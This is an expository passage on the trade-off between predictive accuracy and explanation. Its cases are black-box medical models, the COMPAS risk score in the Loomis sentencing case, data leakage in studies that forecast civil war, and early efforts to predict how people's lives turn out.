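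### Effective treatments that nobody understands

Some medical ethicists think the demand for explanations is misguided. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't fully know why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons removed far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer because of a theory about how the disease returns, until clinical trials showed the theory was wrong. Researchers also hoped that high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A would prevent lung cancer, but in a trial, the people who took them developed it more often. If a black-box model detects disease better than a readable one and hospitals choose the readable one anyway, some patients will die as a result.

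On this view, the pneumonia model correctly identified who was likely to die under the usual care, and the mistake would have been to use it for a different question. Caruana (2022) largely agrees, calling the original model correct for actuarial use, such as by a health insurer, but in need of repair before it guides treatment. The ethicists would allow each model only for the specific decisions on which it has proved accurate, and only after testing it in trials against standard care.

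The comparison with drugs is a good one, but it supports less than it may seem to. Doctors trust a drug whose mechanism is unknown because researchers gave it to some patients and not to others, and compared what happened. A held-out AUC is calculated from old records, without any such intervention. Comparable evidence for a model would come from a trial in which some doctors used it, others did not, and researchers counted the deaths in both groups.

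Other ethicists reply that an interpretable model with a slightly lower score may still do more for patients' health. It could if doctors can spot its mistakes, but readable graphs may also make them too confident in a correlation. A trial could settle this too, by measuring how patients fare when doctors use the model.

Interpretability is most clearly useful before such a trial, when somebody has to decide whether a model is safe enough to try on patients. The 1990s project planned a clinical trial but excluded the neural network, because otherwise an error like the asthma rule would have been discovered only after the network had sent patients home and they had died.

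## A risk score used in sentencing

A judge choosing between prison and probation must decide whether it is safe to send someone home, much as the hospital does. But patients and doctors usually want the same thing, whereas a defendant may lose years of freedom for other people's safety, so the judge has to justify the decision to the defendant as well as to the public. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) concerns whether that justification can include a statistical score with a secret formula.

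### The score and the sentence

Prosecutors charged Eric Loomis with five offences over a drive-by shooting, believing that he had driven the car. Loomis denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other charges, but the agreement still let the judge consider them.

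Before sentencing Loomis, the judge received a background report with a COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) assessment attached. The company Northpointe designed COMPAS to help prison and probation staff plan supervision and treatment. The assessment uses the defendant's criminal file and an interview. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* describes a questionnaire of 137 items, one of which asks whether the defendant's parents were ever in jail. Scores run from 1 to 10, and Northpointe labels 8 and above "high". Loomis scored high on all three scales: misconduct before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending.

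The same report included a warning that the scores were not meant to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The prosecutor cited them as factors in the sentence anyway. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, the risk assessment, and Loomis's history, including his record on supervision. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison and five under supervision.

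Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that using the score violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. He first objected that he could not check the score's accuracy because Northpointe treats the formula as a trade secret. The court replied that he could check the 21 questions and answers about his criminal history, such as the 12 arrests on his record, and could argue that the result was wrong. That answers only half the objection, because a defendant who finds two mistaken arrests cannot tell whether removing them would lower the score, and nobody can argue that the formula gives arrests too much weight without knowing the weight.

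He also objected that the score described a group of people rather than him. The court largely accepted this. Northpointe's guide says that the tool predicts the behaviour of groups, and Wisconsin's Department of Corrections warns that someone who is young and unemployed, with an early first arrest and a history of failing supervision, will score medium or high for violence even if they have never committed a violent offence. But the court held that a judge who weighs the score alongside other factors is still passing an individual sentence.

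Loomis's last objection was that COMPAS took gender into account, though nobody in court knew how. He argued that it counted being male as a risk, while the state argued that it only compared men with men and women with women. The court held that using gender was justified because it makes the scores more accurate, since men reoffend more often than women, and that Loomis had not proved that the judge relied on gender.

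### What the court allowed

The court upheld the sentence. It ruled that judges may consider a score when they decide whether to divert a low-risk offender from prison, whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, and what conditions to impose. They may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor on safe supervision. They must also give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Any background report containing COMPAS scores must warn the judge that:

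1. Northpointe has kept secret how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores.
2. The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals.
3. Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
4. COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a study validating it for Wisconsin.
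5. Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections staff, not for sentencing.

The ruling's permissions and prohibitions are hard to apply together. Deciding whether to divert someone from prison means deciding whether they go there, so a defendant who is denied diversion because of a high score goes to prison partly because of that score. Chief Justice Roggensack tried to clarify the ruling in a separate opinion, writing that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. But considering the score is useful only if it can change some sentences, and those sentences would then depend on it.

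The sentencing judge later said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, which had only corroborated the other factors. That corroboration was weaker than it sounds, because the scores rest largely on criminal history, which the judge had already considered, and two estimates based on the same facts tend to agree even when both are wrong.

Justice Abrahamson, who also wrote separately, thought the court did not understand COMPAS. The justices repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers, but the court had refused to accept a brief from Northpointe. Abrahamson would have required judges to state the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record whenever they considered it.

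### How well the score predicted

The court had mixed evidence on COMPAS's accuracy. A 2007 review for California's prison system found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending there. A later California study found that the general scale met the conventional standard but the violence scale did not, and a New York study reported 71% accuracy. Abrahamson also cited a 2014 study in which four facts (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) predicted as well as COMPAS.

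The best-known test, published two years after the ruling, is *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018), which compared COMPAS with people who had little or no expertise in criminal justice. Dressel and Farid recruited 400 participants online and showed each one 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County, Florida. The participants predicted whether each defendant would reoffend within two years. They were right 62% of the time on average, compared with 65% for COMPAS.

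Dressel and Farid then fitted simple models to the same data. According to the Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*, a logistic regression with seven variables was right 66.6% of the time, compared with 65.4% for COMPAS. A model with only two variables, age and the number of previous convictions, did about as well. Because 48% of the defendants were arrested again, predicting no rearrests at all would have been right 52% of the time. COMPAS was about 13 percentage points more accurate than that.

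Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, suspected that the test had been too easy for the human participants, who saw only a few relevant facts and learned after every prediction whether it was right. Judges see far messier files and may never learn whether a defendant reoffended. When Lin and colleagues nearly replicated the original conditions, people were right 64% of the time, COMPAS 65% and the researchers' own simple model 68%, which was close to the original result. When they switched to violent reoffending, which was much rarer, COMPAS was right 89% of the time, while the participants were right 83% of the time with feedback and 60% without it.

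A model that predicted no violence from anyone would also have scored 89%, because only 11% of these defendants were arrested again for violence. Rankings are more informative. Using data from a southwestern state, Lin and colleagues measured what share of the people who later returned to prison had been ranked in the riskier half. The share was 58% for the participants' ratings, 74% for an older risk tool called LSI-R, and 80% for a new statistical model, compared with 50% for choosing half at random.

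These results support statistical prediction in general more than they support COMPAS. They don't show that the tools predict better than judges, because the participants were members of the public recruited online. On the Broward data, COMPAS did not predict very well, and a rule simple enough to print on a card did about as well. The case therefore raises the questions of whether the score was accurate enough and whether accuracy alone would have been sufficient.

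The court set no minimum accuracy, and a model's accuracy on held-out data cannot determine what the minimum should be. That depends on how bad it is to imprison someone who would not have reoffended, compared with releasing someone who does. It also depends on what the model predicts. The studies of COMPAS used arrests to measure reoffending, but arrests miss many crimes and are more common where there are more police.

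### Reasons a defendant can answer

If Northpointe improved COMPAS until it was right 95% of the time, one defendant in 20 would still get a wrong prediction. That defendant could not show that the prediction was wrong without knowing the reasons for it.

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2021) bases that right on informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent one's own interests to decision-makers and to adjust one's behaviour to their rules. This ability matters most in institutions that have authority over people who did not choose to join, such as criminal courts. Vredenburgh argues that these institutions owe people a causal explanation of how the rules led to a decision and a normative explanation of what justifies the rules. Loomis had neither for his score. He could not find out how 12 arrests contributed to a high rating, or why being male should count at all.

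The complaint about group data, taken by itself, would also rule out ordinary predictions by judges. A judge who expects Loomis to reoffend because he has failed on supervision before is also generalising from other people. But Loomis can dispute that failure or explain the circumstances because it concerns his own conduct, whereas he is not responsible for his sex or a parent's time in jail. This difference is a better reason to object to some of the questions in COMPAS, and it would apply equally to a judge who used the same facts.

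Sentencing also has purposes that no forecast can serve. Besides keeping dangerous people away from others, a sentence is meant to punish, deter and rehabilitate. Even a perfect prediction of future crime would not show how much punishment the past crime deserves. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin gave this as a reason not to use risk scores to set the length of a sentence.

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, extend the criticism to a class of systems. They define *predictive optimization* as using machine learning to predict individuals' future outcomes and then making decisions about them based on those predictions. An example is a college admitting applicants by their predicted first-year grades. The definition excludes colleges that apply a fixed test-score threshold or train a model to imitate their admissions officers.

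They identified 47 possible examples, picked eight with serious consequences, and checked each for seven flaws. COMPAS, which they examined as a tool for decisions before trial, shows how the flaws arise:

- A prediction does not show which intervention would work. High bail set because of a high score may itself make reoffending more likely.
- The model predicts arrests, while the public cares about crimes.
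- The training data may come from other places and earlier years.
- Much of what people do is hard to predict with any method, a limit that studies of whole life courses have tested more directly.
- Errors fall unevenly on different groups.
- Defendants cannot effectively contest the result.
- Some answers are easy to fake. COMPAS asks defendants whether they agree that a hungry person has a right to steal.

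Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default, and that developers should have to show how they avoid the flaws. In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, they say instead that predictive optimization fails "on its own terms", meaning it does not deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency its sellers promise.

The evidence for COMPAS is strong and directly supports six of the seven flaws. Across all eight systems, though, 34 of the 56 ratings rest on partial or circumstantial evidence, often because companies disclose so little. Findings from eight systems chosen for their serious consequences cannot establish that every future system will fail, but they make it reasonable to ask the developer for evidence first, as regulators do with a new drug.

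### Secrecy and complexity

COMPAS was a black box to Loomis because Northpointe would not disclose the formula, though the formula itself might be quite simple. A state can remedy this by buying only tools with published formulas, or a court can order the company to show the formula to the defendant's expert.

Disclosing a formula does not help if it is too complex to follow. Wang and colleagues discuss a proposed model for allocating hip and knee replacements that has 3,305 input variables. Even if the model were a logistic regression with every coefficient published, a patient could hardly work out why it ranked somebody else first. A simpler model would fix this, and the evidence on COMPAS suggests that a simpler risk score would be almost as accurate. A post-hoc explanation is a worse remedy, because a defendant who rebuts it has not necessarily rebutted the score.

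Defenders of secrecy usually argue that people will manipulate a formula they can see. This argument has some merit for questions about attitudes, but none for age and past convictions, which a defendant cannot change.

European law now deals with both obstacles. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The EU Court of Justice held that EU data protection law entitles people to an intelligible explanation of how an automated decision used their data, and that a complex formula is not enough. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. The EU's AI Act adds a further right, set out in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*. People significantly affected by a decision based on certain high-risk systems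 can demand "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the decision's main elements, unless other EU law already gives them that right. According to the timetable in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the Act has generally applied since 2 August 2026, and Article 86 appears to have applied since then too. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules on these high-risk systems, including the rules for classifying them, until 2 December 2027, so it is unclear how much use anyone can make of Article 86 before then.

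### Human judges as the alternative

Judges cannot fully explain their decisions either. Nobody can inspect the weight a judge gives to a defendant's record, and the reasons in a ruling may not be the ones that led the judge to it. In an earlier case, the Wisconsin court had warned against conclusions about human nature that merely seem right at the time. It welcomed risk tools partly as a check on such intuitions.

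But a ruling that poorly explains the judge's thinking can still justify a sentence, if the facts in it are true and the law allows them to count. A defendant can appeal by showing that a fact is false or that the law doesn't allow it to count, and a later defendant can ask for the same treatment. A secret formula doesn't give either defendant the information to do this, but a published one would, so the comparison with judges is a better defence of a public score than of COMPAS.

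Some philosophers doubt that people have a general right to an explanation. *No right to an explanation* argues that they have no such right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation, even for specific bureaucratic decisions about them. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, argues that the explanations people want may be impossible to extract from automated systems, and recommends evaluating the systems by their outcomes instead. Outcomes can reveal that a tool is inaccurate or unfair overall, but they are less useful to a defendant whose file lists somebody else's arrests, because an audit would record that as one error among thousands.

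The stronger argument for scores is that they may be fairer than intuition. A formula gives the same answer for the same facts. It also leaves a record that outsiders can check, which a judge's private hunches do not. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica examined the scores of about 10,000 Broward County defendants and reported that black defendants were far more likely than white ones to be wrongly rated as higher risk. Northpointe disputed the analysis.

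Both sides of that dispute could be right about the numbers. Here is an invented example with 1,000 defendants in each of two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high-risk | 600 | 300 |
| Of these, rearrested | 360 (60%) | 180 (60%) |
| Rated low-risk | 400 | 700 |
| Of these, rearrested | 120 (30%) | 210 (30%) |
| Not rearrested | 520 | 610 |
| Of these, rated high-risk | 240 (46%) | 120 (20%) |

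In both groups, people rated high-risk have a 60% chance of rearrest. Yet among people who were not rearrested, those in group A were more than twice as likely to have been rated high-risk as those in the other group. When groups have different rearrest rates, an imperfect score whose ratings correspond to the same chance of rearrest in each group generally cannot also have the same error rates in each group. More accurate arrest data would not remove the conflict. Someone has to decide which kind of fairness matters more, and a court that adopts a company's score may be accepting the company's choice without knowing it.

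### When a decision turns on a forecast

Some decisions may need only a good prediction. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues call these *prediction policy problems* and give the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella. This decision requires an accurate forecast but not an explanation of what causes rain, because carrying an umbrella has no effect on the weather. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that many public decisions are like this, and that researchers have neglected them by concentrating on causes.

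"Prediction Policy Problems" uses hip and knee replacements as its main example. The operation is painful and its benefits take months to appear, so it is futile for a patient who dies within the year. The researchers used insurance records of older Americans to predict who would die between one and 12 months after surgery. They estimate that reassigning operations from the riskiest 10% of patients to lower-risk ones would avert 10,512 futile operations, but would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived past the year.

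Wang and colleagues object that nearly 80% of the patients who lost their place would lose it because of a wrong prediction. That figure overstates the harm because it leaves out the patients who would receive the operations instead. Their more serious objection is that the risk of dying is not the same as the benefit of the operation, which varies between patients with equal risk. Judging whether the exchange is worthwhile requires knowing how much each group gains from surgery, which is a causal question. Wang and colleagues say they have not come across a real policy problem that is free of such questions.

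Sentencing differs from the umbrella case because prison can change the risk the judge is trying to predict. The American Bar Association recommends risk tools partly because imprisoning low-risk offenders with high-risk ones may make the low-risk offenders more likely to reoffend. A forecast of what a defendant would do on probation is therefore not enough, because the judge also needs to know what the same defendant would do after prison.

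Decisions before trial depend more on prediction, because the court has not yet found the defendant guilty and the question is largely whether they will return to court and stay out of trouble. But Wang and colleagues cite research showing that reminding defendants of their court dates reduces the number who fail to appear. A score can identify people who are likely to miss a hearing, but researchers had to study reminders to learn that they help. A court could reasonably use even a mediocre score to decide who gets an extra reminder, because a wrong prediction would at worst mean an unnecessary text message for the defendant.

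## Forecasting civil war

Whereas hospitals and courts use predictions to make decisions about individuals, political scientists who study civil war mostly want to know why wars begin, so their models have to justify claims about what causes war. Researchers first built models to explain civil wars, but many of the causes they identified were of little use for forecasting. From 2016, others built models to predict civil wars and reported large gains, but these came from data leakage.

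### Significant causes that barely help to forecast

The usual explanatory study uses a table with one row per country per year. Researchers use logistic regression to model whether a civil war began, and report which variables are statistically significant. A variable is significant at the 5% level if chance alone would produce a link at least as strong as the one observed less than 5% of the time. In *The perils of policy by p-value*, Ward, Greenhill and Bakke (2010) found that significant variables in the leading models added little to forecasts of where war would break out. They warned that theory is unlikely to get much beyond broad statements about income per head and population unless researchers routinely test their models on new data.

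A variable can be statistically significant and still predict badly, because significance shows how sure researchers can be that a difference isn't zero, while a useful forecast needs the difference to be large. Suppose researchers have 10,000 country-years, half of them from mountainous countries. War begins in 100 of the mountainous years (2%) and 50 of the others (1%). That difference is about four times its standard error, so it is highly significant. But a forecast of war for every mountainous year would be wrong 98% of the time. The AUC, here the chance of ranking a random war year above a random peaceful one, is only 0.58. With four times as much data and the same rates, the difference would be about eight standard errors, but the AUC would still be 0.58.

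A variable can also be significant by chance. If researchers try 20 variables that have nothing to do with war, on average one will pass the 5% test. Testing on new data will usually expose such a variable, which is a good reason to follow Ward and colleagues' advice. But a researcher can't tell from a poor forecast whether mountains were significant by chance or have a real but modest effect, perhaps by sheltering rebels.

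*Toward a new generation of conflict prediction* (Ward, 2013) called predictive tests "one gold standard of model development" in the study of conflict. Its model forecast political conflict month by month, up to six months ahead, and was about as accurate in these forecasts as on the previous ten years of data.

### Should psychology put prediction first?

Tal Yarkoni and Jacob Westfall made a more general version of this case for psychology in 2017. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Making the Case for Prediction Over Explanation*, they see the field's replication crisis as a failure of prediction. Psychologists too often fit a model to one experiment's data and report a low p-value, and the model then fails to predict the results when somebody repeats the experiment. Yarkoni and Westfall agree with Shmueli that the best explanatory model is not generally the best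 predictive one, and they want psychologists to choose prediction more often. They recommend machine learning because it can combine many small influences, which probably produce much of human behaviour.

The Association for Psychological Science illustrates the approach with a study of 58,000 Facebook users by Michal Kosinski and colleagues. A model based on the pages people had "liked" distinguished Democrats from Republicans in 85% of cases and measured one personality trait, openness, nearly as accurately as a personality test.

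In *Putting Psychology to the Test* (2021), Rocca and Yarkoni add that psychologists get very little corrective feedback. When civil engineers miscalculate, bridges fall down, but a psychologist can use p-values for years and still wrongly believe that a value below 0.05 means a 95% probability that the hypothesis is correct.

The philosopher Ed Erwin replied in a comment on the Association's article that there is no need to choose between prediction and explanation. A correct prediction supports a theory only if researchers have ruled out equally credible rivals that predict the same thing, and a weak or trivial prediction does not test the theory. The Facebook study's accuracy, for example, is compatible with almost any explanation of why people's politics and their "likes" are correlated.

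Psychologists can also check an explanation by experiment, which *Prediction and Explanation in a Postmodern World* describes as their principal instrument. A randomised experiment can show that a treatment changes behaviour even if people vary too much for anyone to predict what an individual will do. So poor prediction is weaker evidence against a theory in psychology than Yarkoni and Westfall suggest. Political scientists can't randomly assign poverty or mountainous terrain to countries, so tests on new data are more valuable to them.

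### The random forest's lead

By 2016 some political scientists had followed the advice to make predictions. David Muchlinski and colleagues trained a random forest to predict the onset of civil war and reported an AUC of 0.94 on held-out data. Three logistic regressions from the explanatory literature scored between 0.69 and 0.90. By 2019 three more papers had reported that complex models predicted civil war better than logistic regression, some by a wide margin.

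Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, checked these results by reviewing the code. They began with 124 papers and kept the 12 that predicted civil war with models tested on separate data and shared their complete code and data. They found errors in four, all published in leading political science journals. These four were the only ones of the 12 that claimed complex models were better. An earlier version of the study, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, gives the scores before and after correction.

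| Paper and measure | Model | Reported | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues (2016), AUC | Random forest | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| | Logistic regression (Hegre and Sambanis) | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood (2017), AUC | Random forest | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| | Logistic regression (Fearon and Laitin) | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Wang (2019), AUC | AdaBoost (many small decision trees) | 0.94 | 0.82 |
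| | Logistic regression (Hegre and Sambanis) | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Kaufman and colleagues (2019), accuracy | AdaBoost | 99.0% | 97.4% |
| | Logistic regression | 98.7% | 97.2% |

The logistic regressions did this well even though political scientists had designed them to explain past wars rather than predict new ones. Where complex models still scored higher, the difference was tiny, and in Wang's case it depended on how the data were split. *What is a claim in ML-oriented research* (2021) points out that some of the researchers had shuffled the years before splitting the data, so a model could be trained on 1995 and then tested on 1985. When Kapoor and Narayanan trained Wang's models on earlier years and tested them on later ones, AdaBoost scored 0.77 and the logistic regression 0.80.

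The inputs to Kaufman and colleagues' models included variables that recorded the war itself, such as the number of civil wars in progress and how long the war lasted. The researchers also chose a weak benchmark, which always predicted peace and was right 86.1% of the time. A rule that predicts war if there was a war last year, and peace otherwise, is right 97.5% of the time, and no corrected model beat it.

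### How filling in gaps gives away the answer

The other three papers shared a subtler leak. Records from countries at risk of civil war have many missing values, which researchers usually fill in with software that estimates them from the values present. Muchlinski and colleagues ran this software on the training and held-out data together, and included the outcome column, which recorded whether war had begun. The software therefore filled gaps in the held-out data partly from the outcomes that the forest was supposed to predict.

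A simplified version of Kapoor and Narayanan's simulation shows how much this can matter. Suppose war begins in half of all cases, and the only predictor is an economic indicator that averages 0 in peaceful years and 1 in war years. Its standard deviation is 1 in both, so the two groups overlap considerably. The best rule is to predict war when the indicator is above 0.5, and with complete data it is right 69% of the time.

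Now delete some of the values and fill the gaps in one of two ways:

- With the leak, the software sees the outcome and fills in the average for that outcome, which is 0 for peace and 1 for war. The rule then gets every filled-in case right.
- Without the leak, the software doesn't see the outcome and fills in the overall average of 0.5. The rule can then only guess, and is right half the time.

| Values missing | Accuracy with the leak | Accuracy without it |
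|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 69% |
| 50% | 85% | 60% |
| 95% | 98% | 51% |

In the bottom row, for example, the leaky figure is 0.95 × 100% + 0.05 × 69%. The model seems to predict better when more data is missing. In Muchlinski and colleagues' held-out data, more than 95% of the values were missing, which they did not report, and 70 of the 90 variables had no values at all.

In this example, a logistic regression would gain as much as a forest. On the real data, the forest gained more because of how the software had filled in missing values. The most important variable in the forest was agricultural exports as a share of the economy. Its recorded values overlapped heavily between war and peace, but the filled-in values fell into separate narrow bands for each. A forest can predict peace when exports fall between two particular values. A logistic regression has only one coefficient for exports,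 so its predicted risk can only rise or only fall as exports grow.

Colaresi and Mahmood, and then Wang, reused a dataset whose missing values Muchlinski and colleagues had already filled in, so their work had the same leak. Two published critiques of the 2016 paper missed the leak, and it remained in the revised code that Muchlinski and colleagues provided in their reply. The mistake is easy to make for someone trained in explanatory work, where filling in the whole dataset at once is an ordinary step before analysis. In predictive work, filling in missing values is part of building the model, so it must not use the held-out answers.

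The corrected scores don't show that forests are worse. Three of the four papers used versions of the same dataset, so the re-runs are not four independent tests. The corrected scores for the 2016 paper are particularly unreliable, because Kapoor and Narayanan still had to fill in over 95% of the held-out data. Their method gave the same country different amounts of rough terrain in different years. They say they don't endorse testing on such a dataset.

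But the re-runs do remove the reason for thinking that forests were much better. Before them, an obvious explanation for the forest's lead was that civil wars arise from thresholds and interactions among many causes, which a forest can represent and a simple logistic regression cannot. Anyone looking for specific causes would have started with agricultural exports. Either idea could still be true, but the forest's lead was not evidence for it. Batch normalization and random rewards had produced real gains, whereas a theory of why the forest won would have explained something that had not happened. Breiman's advice to get accuracy first and then ask why works only if someone has checked the accuracy.

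### Eight kinds of leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan sort leakage into eight kinds:

1. Researchers score a model on the data they trained it on.
2. They process training and test data together, as when filling gaps.
3. They use both sets to choose which variables to include.
4. The same case appears in both sets, as when benchmark problems turn up in a language model's training text.
5. The model uses a variable it should not have, such as a patient's blood-pressure drugs to predict high blood pressure.
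6. The test data include cases from before the training data.
7. Training and test cases are related, such as two tissue samples from one patient.
8. The test cases are unrepresentative. One autism study, for example, left out the borderline cases, which are the hardest to diagnose.

Earlier writers did not count the eighth kind as leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan include it because, like the others, it creates misleading links between variables and outcomes and inflates scores.

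Their 2023 paper counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by its May 2024 update, drawn from 41 reviews. This is the broadest evidence so far that held-out scores often overstate how well models predict. It shows that leakage is widespread, but not what share of all papers have it, because the list includes only reviews that found errors. In those reviews, the share ranges from 18 of 122 papers in one on brain imaging to 156 of 171 in one on legal research. The true total is probably higher than 648, since most reviewers read only the papers, not the code.

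Kapoor and Narayanan don't blame these failures on carelessness. Narayanan admits to several in his own applied work and expects more. They also note that a failed re-run shows only that the evidence for a claim falls short, and the claim may still be true.

They first proposed a "model info sheet" of 21 questions, in which researchers argue that their test data are separate from their training data, that every variable is legitimate, and that the test cases represent the population the claim is about. They report that it would have revealed the leaks in all four civil war papers. They then joined 17 other researchers, including Malik, to write a broader checklist called REFORMS, which is set out in *Checklist for reporting ML-based science* by Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues. Researchers using it first state which population their claim is about, why they chose that population, and why they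 are using machine learning. In the next module, they provide what others need to reproduce the result, starting with the dataset. *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* mentions a 2020 cancer paper in *Nature* that was cited over 600 times before anyone found leakage in it.

A checklist can make researchers think about a step they would otherwise do automatically, such as filling in missing data. But their answers can be wrong, and nobody can verify them without the code and data.

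A checklist also wouldn't catch cases where one model outperforms another by chance. Nine of the 12 civil war papers compared models without any measure of uncertainty. Blair and Sambanis (2020) reported that a model based on theory about how conflicts escalate outperformed the other models, with an AUC of 0.85. Their test data contained only 11 outbreaks of war, so the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.66 to 0.95, and Kapoor and Narayanan found no significant difference between the models. Researchers who favour theory can therefore also end up explaining a difference in performance that may not exist.

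### Forecasts made before the war

The surest way to prevent leakage is to forecast events that have not happened yet. VIEWS, the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System, runs public competitions that do this. In the first, teams predicted changes in the number of people killed in armed conflicts. The organisers concluded in PRIO's *The Results of a Prediction Competition* that complex models were perhaps the best individual tools. But *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) reports that most entries in that first competition did worse, on common measures, than a benchmark model that always predicted no change. The two findings are compatible, because a few complex models can perform best while most entries do worse than the benchmark.

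For the second competition, 13 teams forecast monthly deaths from July 2024 to June 2025, using data that ended in April 2024. They also made forecasts for each year from 2018 to 2023, for which the outcomes were already known. Some teams forecast deaths by country, and others by squares about 55 kilometres across in Africa and the Middle East.

The teams had to give probabilities for different numbers of deaths, because an average hides the risk that matters most. A 1% chance of 120 deaths and a 60% chance of two deaths both average 1.2, but only one of them is a warning of a massacre. The main measure was the continuous ranked probability score,

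CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx,

where F(x) is the forecast probability of x deaths or fewer, y is the actual number, and 1[x ≥ y] is 1 if x is at least y and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. Suppose one team gives a 90% chance of no deaths and a 10% chance of 101, while a more worried team gives a 50% chance of none and a 50% chance of 120. If nobody dies, the confident team scores 101 × 0.1² = 1.01 and the worried team 120 × 0.5² = 30. If 101 people die, the confident team scores 101 × 0.9² = 81.81 and the worried team still scores 30. Overconfidence in peace is therefore expensive when war comes.

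Some entries were very simple. Drauz and Becker, for example, used each country's own recent death counts as the range of possible outcomes. This method is easy to understand, but by design it can't predict a change in trend. Bodentien and Rüter, who also submitted a simple entry, chose how many past months to use by minimising the entry's score "in the test set", according to the competition's preprint (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024, *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge*). If that wording is exact, this is leakage, and it would make the entry's results for the earlier years look better than they should. It could not have affected the forecasts for 2024–25, because the outcomes were not yet known.

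Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2025), one of the teams, published the best-documented comparison with simple benchmarks in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*. They combined several kinds of decision-tree model. One part estimated whether anybody would die in a given square and month, and the other estimated how many. For 2018 to 2023, their models beat benchmarks based on past conflict on almost every measure, but only marginally in absolute terms.

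Mittermaier and colleagues argue that such small differences matter. In the average month of their training data, fewer than 0.4% of squares had any deaths, so nearly all of a model's score comes from places where peace was easy to predict. When they simulated forecasts of varying quality, small differences in score corresponded to sizeable differences in accuracy. Their models also clearly beat the benchmarks when they counted only countries and years with some violence. This comparison is useful, but it leaves out the false alarms in peaceful countries, where the benchmarks did better.

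Complex models now seem to have a small advantage over simple rules based on past violence. Those rules are not logistic regressions, so the result doesn't settle the 2016 paper's comparison. One year's ranking of models may also depend on a few wars. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025), which tests a newer model against the VIEWS forecasts, counts conflict deaths in 77 countries in the year to July 2025, including 57,166 in Ukraine.

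The competitions also help to explain why significant causes are such poor predictors of war. Mittermaier and colleagues note that no known combination of causes is enough to produce a war, and that very similar situations often turn out differently. Many causes, such as mountainous terrain, change too slowly to show when a war will start. Forecasters therefore rely heavily on recent violence, and are much better at identifying places at risk than at predicting when fighting will break out. Recent violence is a good predictor partly because it stands in for causes that nobody has measured.

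Some newer forecasting models are easier to follow. *The geometry of conflict* (Schincariol, 2026) uses only past death counts and traces each forecast to earlier periods when the counts followed a similar pattern. An official can look up those earlier conflicts and judge whether the comparison is fair. To learn why they escalated, or what might have prevented it, the official would still need a study of causes.

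## Predicting how lives turn out

Sociologists who study the life course, a person's path through school, work and family, have far more examples to learn from than forecasters of civil wars, which are rare. They have surveys that follow thousands of families for years, national registers covering millions of people, and decades of research on what shapes a life. Three large studies have used such data to test how well anyone can predict what will happen to a particular person. The predictions ranged from poor to moderate, and the most complex models seldom did much better than simple ones.

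### The Fragile Families Challenge

The first study used a survey of children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Interviewers had spoken to parents, teachers and eventually the children themselves, at birth and at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. In 2017 the data from age 15 existed but outside researchers had not yet seen them. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, used that interval to run a competition, the Fragile Families Challenge. It followed the *common task method*, which is usual in machine learning but rare in social science:

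1. An organiser chooses the outcomes to predict, the data and one measure of error.
2. Every participant gets the same data, including the outcomes for some of the cases, and may use any method.
3. Participants predict the outcomes that the organiser has held back.
4. The organiser scores all the entries in the same way.

With this design, nobody can dismiss a poor result as one researcher's bad choice of method, or a good one as overfitting.

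Participants received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the child's birth to age 9. For half the families they also received six outcomes from age 15: the child's school grades and grit (perseverance), the family's material hardship, whether it had faced eviction, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job or joined a training programme. In total, 160 teams submitted valid entries.

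Salganik and colleagues reported the scores as

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where the sums run over the held-out families, y is the actual outcome, ŷ is the prediction and ȳ is the average outcome in the training data. Perfect predictions score 1. Predicting the training average for everybody scores 0, and a model that does worse than that has a negative score.

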